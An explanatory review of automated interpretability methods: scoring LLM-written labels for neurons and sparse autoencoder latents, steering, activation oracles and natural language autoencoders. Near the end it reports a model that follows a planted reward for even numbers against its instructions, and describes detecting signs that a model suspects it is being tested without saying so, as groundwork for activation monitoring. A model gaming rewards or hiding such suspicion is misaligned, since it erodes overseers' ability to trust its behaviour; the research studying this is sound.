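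Many researchers still start with a unit's top-activating examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for instance, generates each description from ten texts drawn at random from the 100 that activate a latent most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects to the similar practice of evaluating descriptions only against the most activating inputs, and instead compares each description with activations across all inputs.

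The effect of weak activations depends on the next layer. If that layer keeps only the highest value in each region of an image, as some layers in Inception V1 do, weak activations often have no effect. If it adds up the activations of many units, the weak ones can together outweigh a strong one.

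## How well do written labels predict what a model unit does?

A large language model has far too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers have another language model write the labels. They usually check a label by testing whether someone who has only the label can predict when the unit will be active. A label can pass this check even if it misses most of the unit's activity or gives no information about how the unit affects the model.

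### Writing a label and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description. It then used only this description to estimate the neuron's activation on every token of some test passages. The score, called the simulation score, is the correlation between the estimated and the real activations:

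score = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

Here *a*ᵢ is the real activation on token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the estimate, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages. The score is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Five of the ten test passages contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other five were random, so the score depends mainly on how well a label separates strong activations from no activation.

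Most of the labels scored poorly, but OpenAI reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. It also acknowledged that the labels don't describe how a neuron affects later layers. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops would get the same label whether it causes the model to capitalise the next word or helps it count sentences.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper scores for the latents of sparse autoencoders. A latent is inactive on nearly every token, so they thought it more important to predict whether it is active than how strongly. In their detection test, a language model reads the label and decides which passages activate the latent. In their fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether these are the tokens that activate the latent. Detection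 rewards a label for describing the right kind of passage, and fuzzing rewards it for identifying the right words. If the test contains equal numbers of active and inactive examples, then

accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples recognised + share of inactive examples rejected)

Human ratings of 81 labels correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

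### A label that fits every top example

Suppose a unit is active on 100,000 of 10 million tokens, and its label fits all of its top 20 examples. The label is true of 50,000 tokens in the whole collection, and the unit is active on 20,000 of these. Two measures describe how well the label fits:

precision = tokens where the label is true and the unit is active / tokens where the label is true = 20,000 / 50,000 = 40%

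recall = tokens where the label is true and the unit is active / tokens where the unit is active = 20,000 / 100,000 = 20%

The label is therefore wrong about most of the tokens it describes and misses most of the unit's activity, although the examples looked perfect.

The usual scores can hide either error. The table compares this label with a much broader one, which is true of 500,000 tokens, including all 100,000 that activate the unit. The last two columns give the expected accuracy in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, assuming the scoring model applies the label correctly.

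| Label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, active tokens from the whole range | Accuracy, only the strongest active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% | 20% | 60% | 99.8% |
| Broad | 20% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The narrow label looks almost perfect if the test uses only the strongest activations. Testing the whole range reveals its low recall, but the broad label still scores 98%, even though the unit is inactive on four fifths of the tokens the label describes. Those 400,000 tokens are only 4% of all the inactive ones, so a random sample of inactive tokens contains few of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also describes how scores that depend mostly on recall favour broad labels, even inaccurate ones.

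Choosing which examples to write the label from involves a similar trade-off. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the examples that most strongly activated a unit were better for ruling out passages that didn't activate it, but worse for identifying passages that activated it weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation covered more of the unit's activity but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

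### Errors in the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences containing words or phrases that fit each label. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated each neuron and checked whether its label covered them.

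Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not do better on the new test. The precision figure gives rare and common words equal weight, so it may differ from precision in ordinary text. But the new test can expose errors that simulation misses. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001", five random passages will rarely include "2001", so simulation will rarely reveal the error.

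Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". An experimenter replaces a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation when the prompt contains 2000 instead of 2023. If the neuron carries the year to the later layers, the model should now answer 2001.

They did this with groups of neurons on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. For most tasks, neurons with high-scoring labels for the relevant concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the exception, but even then the labels did worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test inputs. Those neurons had strong effects, so the labels' poor results cannot be explained by tests that were unable to detect effects. No single neuron changed an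 answer in any of the tasks they tried.

### High scores from random networks

A label's score compares a unit's activations with text, so a label can score perfectly even if its unit has no connection to later layers.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show that latents can get good labels even when the network has learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores were about the same with trained and random weights in the largest model, but random weights gave lower scores in smaller models.

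Even a random network produces consistent activity for a given word, so an autoencoder can find a latent for it. Heap and colleagues checked this by giving every occurrence of a token a new random input vector, which made the scores fall to nearly chance. They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, counted over its top examples. A latent that responds to one token has an *H* of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, *H* rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay low. The labels from random networks may therefore be quite accurate, but they mostly describe particular words and not anything the network computes.

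Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. Each latent's direction starts out random and normally changes freely during training, but here it had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On a detection test, the labels for these latents were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder. The restricted autoencoder also did about as well as the ordinary one in tests that used latents to identify topics or edit facts.

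This result is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it sounds, because the latents could learn a good deal without moving far from their starting directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in the layer of Gemma 2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues studied, which has 2,304 dimensions. The autoencoder was also free to learn which inputs should activate each latent. When the researchers fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

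They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Their experiments with artificial data, where they knew the true features, support this reading. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance in the activity but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth explained about as much variance and recovered 43%.

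### What a unit does to the output

The inputs that activate a unit may differ from the words it makes the model produce. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

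They wrote labels from outputs in two ways. The first multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activity into a score for each token, and lists the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers most. The second raises the unit's activation while the model reads random text, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

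Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a unit's effect on outputs by generating three sets of texts, one while amplifying the labelled unit and two while amplifying random units. A language model then picked the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Labels based on outputs generally did better on this test, while labels based on top examples did better at predicting what activates the unit. Combining the two kinds usually improved performance on both tests.

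The researchers also compared the two kinds of label for 100 latents:

| Relation between the labels | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

This comparison included only labels that had passed both tests. Even accurate labels therefore often describe different sides of a unit.

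Labels based on how a latent affects the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these labels to write prompts for latents that had seemed never to be active. The prompts activated 62% of such latents in the residual stream, but only 9% in the feed-forward layers.

The difference matters most for steering, which means raising a latent's activation to push the model's text towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent two scores based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent favours them after the neutral prompt "In my experience,":

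output score = *P*(amplified) − *P*(normal), where *P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

Here *p* is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, *r* is that token's rank, and *V* is the vocabulary size.

In two versions of Gemma 2, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores. Few scored high on both. One latent that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. A latent can have a clear trigger and still get a low input score. The unit that links business to war would score low because the words that activate it differ from the words it promotes.

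Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose latents for a steering benchmark called AxBench. The table shows the average results for two layers, where higher is better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
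| Asking for the concept in the prompt, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the results AxBench reported. In their own experiment, though, choosing latents by output score improved the result by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other. The higher average covers only the latents that passed the filter, so it does not show that every concept has a latent suitable for steering. Still, the output score clearly helps to find suitable latents.

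Paulo and colleagues had found similar evidence using a score for how well a label describes the effect of amplifying a latent. Amplifying one latent made the model write words about reputation, but the latent's label predicted its activations poorly, with a detection score of 0.6. Across latents, this intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. The intervention score also distinguished a trained autoencoder from a random one.

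### Concepts with several latents, and latents with gaps

A sparse autoencoder may divide one concept among several latents, which is called feature splitting. Suppose one latent responds to contracts, another to court rulings and a third to statutes, and the three kinds of text are equally common. If a language model labels all three latents "legal language", each label has a recall of 100% but a precision of 33%. Steering with only one of the latents may also miss part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering with only the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not optimal, and suggests including related latents produced by splitting.

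In feature absorption, a latent is inactive in some cases where its label applies because a more specific latent activates instead. Korznikov and colleagues list this among the known faults of sparse autoencoders. Suppose one latent represents "fruit" and another "banana". Since every banana is a fruit, the autoencoder can reduce activity by building the fruit direction into the banana latent and leaving the fruit latent off. It can also reduce activity by using a single latent for "red triangle".

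Absorption is hard to detect by testing a label's accuracy. Suppose the label "fruit" is true of 100,000 of 10 million tokens, but the latent does not activate on 40,000 of them, which name a few common fruits. All of the latent's active examples fit the label, so the label's recall is 100%, but its precision is only 60%. On a test with equal numbers of active and random inactive tokens, the label's expected accuracy would still be 99.8%.

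*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines a related effect, in which some latents that are active for a noun become inactive when the prompt adds an adjective. Labels for these latents tended to score only slightly lower than labels for latents that stayed active, so a label's score poorly predicts whether its latent has this problem.

### Searching and monitoring with imperfect labels

Labels can be useful even if they do not explain how the model works. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that used labelled latents to find patterns in collections of text. For example, a latent labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" predicted lower restaurant ratings. A researcher can check such a pattern by reading the reviews, whether or not the language model uses the latent for anything.

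Monitoring is more demanding. If the unit with the narrow label were used as an alarm for the concept the label names, it would detect only 40% of the relevant tokens, and 80% of its alarms would be false. It might still catch most relevant documents. If a document mentions the concept ten times and the misses are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that the unit responds at least once. With absorption, the misses are not independent, because the latent may fail to respond to the same word every time. The unit would also respond to about eight unrelated tokens in every thousand. Counting only strong activations would reduce these false alarms but miss more of the relevant tokens that activate the unit weakly.

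Researchers have also made the scores stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on examples from every quarter of a latent's activation range. It also includes inactive examples that activate a latent with a similar direction, so a label that is too broad is more likely to fail. Two different language models write labels and test each other's. *SharedSAE* (2026) measures separately whether a description picks out the latent and whether changing the latent affects the behaviour described. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether latents respond to the same sentence in other languages and scripts, including Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters.

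The scores themselves can be unreliable, however. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated the labelling and scoring of about 250 latents per experiment in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured how consistently the scores distinguished one latent from another:

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent across repetitions)

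A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency. In the table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for the larger Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the labels | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
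| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference, but choosing new examples almost completely changed which latents scored well. Reliability is also low when most latents have similar scores, so a low value does not necessarily mean that scores varied wildly. Average scores were much more stable. For Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. These averages may be adequate for describing a whole autoencoder, but they are little help for picking individual latents. On both simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one set of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

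## What should an explanation of a unit contain besides its strongest response?

A label based on top-activating examples is a hypothesis about a unit's strongest responses. To explain the unit, a researcher also has to find out how it behaves over the rest of its range, how the features that drive it combine, and what the rest of the network does with its activity. The table lists six checks.

| Check | Method | Sign that the label is wrong or incomplete |
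|---|---|---|
| Whole range | Sample inputs from every level of activation, including negative ones, and predict the activations from the label | The predictions work only for the strongest activations |
| Combinations | Present the candidate features separately and together | The effect of one feature depends on another, and the label does not mention this |
| Controls | Repeat the procedure with random directions, an untrained network or shuffled trials | The controls score about as well as the unit |
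| Output | Read the unit's outgoing weights, or raise and lower its activity | The effects on the output have no clear relation to the label |
| Ablation | Remove the unit alone, then together with similar units | The output changes only when the whole group is missing, or the damage has nothing to do with the label |
| Readout | Fit a decoder with the unit and another without it | The second decoder does just as well, or does worse at something the label does not mention |

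### Testing two features together

Suppose all of a unit's top examples contain both feature A, a question, and feature B, a medical term. A researcher writes four sets of texts, with neither feature, only A, only B, or both, and keeps them as similar as possible otherwise. The researcher then measures the unit's average activation for each set.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1.0 | 2.5 |
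| With A | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Feature A alone adds 1.0 and feature B alone adds 1.5. If the unit simply added these effects, its activation for texts with both features would be

1.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 3.5

The measured value is 8.0, so the interaction is 8.0 − 3.5 = 4.5.

The label "responds to A and B" fits this unit, but it would fit an additive unit with activations of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 equally well. Both units respond to each feature alone, and their responses to the four conditions have the same order, with the strongest when both features are present. Their top examples could be identical. A better label for the first unit would be "responds weakly to A or B alone and much more strongly to both together".

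Changing one feature at a time would not reliably reveal the difference. If a text has both features, removing A lowers the activation by 5.5 and removing B lowers it by 6.0, so each feature seems to have a large effect of its own. If a text has neither, adding A or B has only a small effect. The researcher needs to test all four conditions (neither feature, A alone, B alone and both) to see that the large and small effects come from the same interaction.

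Each average must also be taken over enough texts. With 25 texts per condition and a standard deviation of 3 within each condition, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × 3/√25 = 1.2. An interaction of 4.5 is then nearly four standard errors from zero, although the effect of A alone is barely distinguishable from noise.

Whether two features interact can also depend on the scale. If features multiplied the activation instead of adding to it, A would double it and B would multiply it by 2.5, so both together would give 5.0. The measured 8.0 is higher than this too, so the unit has an interaction on either scale. A measured value of 5.0 would have been an interaction only on the additive scale.

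Ten candidate features can be combined in 1,024 ways, but testing every pair takes only 56 conditions: one with no features, ten with one feature and 45 with two. These conditions would miss any interaction that needs three features.

### Testing whether later layers use the interaction

The factorial check describes what drives the unit. To test whether later layers use the interaction, the researcher can subtract 4.5 from the unit's activation only when both features are present, which makes the unit additive on average.

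Suppose the network's score for a particular next word is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 6 with both. The score then has an interaction of 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4. If the subtraction lowers the last score from 6 to 2, the interaction in the score disappears, which shows that it depended on the interaction in the unit. If the score stays at 6, either later layers don't use the unit's extra activity or other units supply the same combination. Making the same change to several similar units at once can help distinguish these two explanations. As a control, the researcher should also subtract 4.5 from unrelated units, in case any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

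This intervention is gentler than ablation, because an activation of 3.5 is within the unit's ordinary range, while zero may not be.

The readout check also needs to include combinations of features. If all the other units respond additively to A and B, a linear decoder without this unit may still recognise each feature almost perfectly, but it could no longer compute their exclusive-or. A researcher who tested only the two features named in the label would not notice the loss.

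### How much of the range matters?

Some recent evidence suggests that weak activations matter relatively little. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed a text, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

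This is a good reason to focus on strong activations, but not to rely on a short list of top examples, which omits the negative extreme and covers only a small part of the top 3%.

Tigges and colleagues also tested their labels against the neuron's function. After removing a neuron, they replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had estimated from the label. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The test is more demanding than using the labels to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts, which could be done with 95% accuracy.

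One approach groups a neuron's responses by the circuits that drive it and use its output, rather than by the topics of the texts that activate it. By this standard, most neurons have one function or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are still polysemantic. On this evidence, single neurons can be a reasonable place to start if the explanation of each neuron includes its connections.

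### Two latents for "green"

Connections matter most when units look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents, from a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, that are both active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Their top examples are similar, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

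The two latents influence different later latents. The first connects to latents for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The second connects mostly to latents for the hexadecimal colour codes programmers use. This suggested a new test, asking the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second latent now changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

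Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike but of which only one changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the one that mattered. The score for the correct latent was

(predicted rank − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one. With only the top examples, the average score was 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words each latent promotes improved it to 0.446, and adding its downstream connections as well improved it to 0.355. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. But even with all three kinds of information, the ranking was far from perfect, so connections are better for choosing which latents to test than for replacing the test.

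### Describing a population first

An explanation can also start with the population and then describe each unit's place in it. A common method is to find a direction, or a subspace of several directions, from which a linear readout can decode a variable. An observer could then infer the variable from the activity, but the network itself may not use that direction or subspace.

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, showed that a signal can be decoded from a network's activity even if it has little effect on the network's choices. They trained a recurrent network of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A linear decoder found a strong motion signal even on colour trials, when the network's choices did not depend on motion. But pushing the network's activity along the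 decoder's axis had little effect on its choices, even on motion trials.

The best direction for decoding a variable can be a poor one for changing the behaviour that depends on it. For example, suppose unit 1's activity is *s* + *n* and unit 2's is *n*, where *s* is a signal and *n* is shared noise. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers *s* exactly, so the decoder's axis is (1, −1). Suppose also that the network's output is the sum of the two activities. The output depends on *s*, because a stronger signal raises unit 1 alone. But moving the activity along the decoder's axis does not change the output, because it raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2 by the same amount.

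Langdon and Engel instead fitted a small circuit to the network's activity and choices together. It has eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice:

**y** = **Qx**

d**x**/d*t* = −**x** + ReLU(**Wx** + **Vu**)

Here **y** lists the activities of the 50 units and **x** those of the eight nodes. **W** contains the connections between the nodes, and **V** contains the connections from the inputs **u** to the nodes. Each row of **Q** gives the weights with which one unit combines the nodes. An explanation of a unit therefore consists of its eight weights and the circuit that determines the nodes' activities.

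This model explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity. In the fitted circuit, the context nodes inhibit whichever stimulus nodes are irrelevant, so colour hardly affects the choice on motion trials. A unit can therefore show an interaction without producing it. For example, a unit that only copies a colour node will respond to colour in one context and much less in the other, because the inhibition occurs earlier. A factorial check would reveal this interaction but not where it comes from.

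Langdon and Engel could test the circuit because they had access to every connection in the network. The connections they inferred from activity alone correlated at 0.89 with the corresponding pattern in the real connections. When they weakened the pattern of connections through which the motion context inhibits colour, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as expected from the circuit. Pushing activity along the circuit's motion axis also shifted the choices, but the same push along the decoder's axis did not.

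They then fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had performed the same task. The irrelevant stimulus was again suppressed in the fitted model, a result that earlier analyses of these recordings had not shown. As a control, they shuffled the neurons' responses across conditions but kept the task intact. Circuits fitted to the shuffled data could still perform the task, but their connections varied more, so the original neural data had constrained the result.

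The evidence from the monkeys is weaker than the evidence from the network. The circuit's subspace captured only 11% of the variance in one monkey's recorded activity and 7% in the other's. Fitting a version of the model without connections between the nodes to the same data gave a lower estimate of suppression, so the estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions. The researchers could not intervene in existing recordings, so they compared error trials with correct ones. When colour and motion called for different choices, the irrelevant stimulus was less suppressed on error trials, which is consistent with the circuit's predictions but only shows a correlation.

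### Translating activity into text

Researchers have begun to train language models to describe another language model's whole activation pattern in words. One such model, called an activation oracle, takes the other model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training the oracle for the smallest model took only ten hours of processor time.

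An activation oracle may fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information that activations contain and the information that the oracle can put into words. The answers an oracle does give can also be too generic to check, as about half of the free-text answers were in a test on safety tasks described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

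To train an oracle, researchers need activations whose content they already know. Natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One turns an activation vector **h** into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

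variance explained = 1 − average |**h** − **ĥ**|² / average |**h** − **h̄**|²

where **ĥ** is the reconstruction and **h̄** is the average activation vector. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text contains a good deal of information about the activations but does not account for 20–40% of their variance. The missing part could be important, since an additive approximation of neuron *ab* explained two thirds of its variance and still failed to capture the exclusive-or.

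The reconstruction also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references in the description to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activity. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time.

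That result could mean only that the word "mouse" in the edited text made the same word more likely in the output. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions included a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, though the edit did not mention odd numbers. The edit also worked better than pushing the activity in a random direction.

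### How far can one trust the descriptions?

The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than specific details, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training while reconstruction improved, so a better reconstruction score does not mean a more truthful description.

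A statement about what the model believes is much harder to check than a statement about the text, which one can check by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They could not observe the suspicion itself, so they changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken it, for example by making a test more realistic. The signs in the descriptions became more or less frequent as expected.

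A transcript was counted as suspicious if any of the descriptions taken at 50 random tokens mentioned a test. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of one another, this rule would flag about 40% of transcripts. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is fairly good evidence that the method detects something related to testing, but weaker evidence that any particular sentence in a description reports a belief.

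The descriptions have been most useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, so the researchers looked for and found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers.

Interest in such tools has grown as the largest laboratories have become less confident that they can explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components. One reason is that newer models can do more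 of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's output, and uses this to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. The lens is a single linear map at each layer, so it cannot make up a story as a language model can, but it also cannot show how the listed concepts relate to one another.

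### What does not carry over from brains

Neuroscientists developed many of their methods because they can record only some of a brain's neurons and can rarely change one without disturbing others. A researcher with access to a language model's weights can read every activation and connection, run the same input again with a single change, and undo the change afterwards. Because researchers can test a unit's role directly, they have less reason to infer it from the unit's responses alone. The model's activations can also repeat exactly when the input is the same, so noise correlations between trials, which can make an untuned neuron valuable, need not arise.

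Nonlinear mixing and redundancy do carry over, because they come from how a network computes and not from how researchers record it, so complete access does not remove them. He and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. They recommend working at several levels at once by asking what problem a system solves, what steps it uses, and which units carry out those steps.
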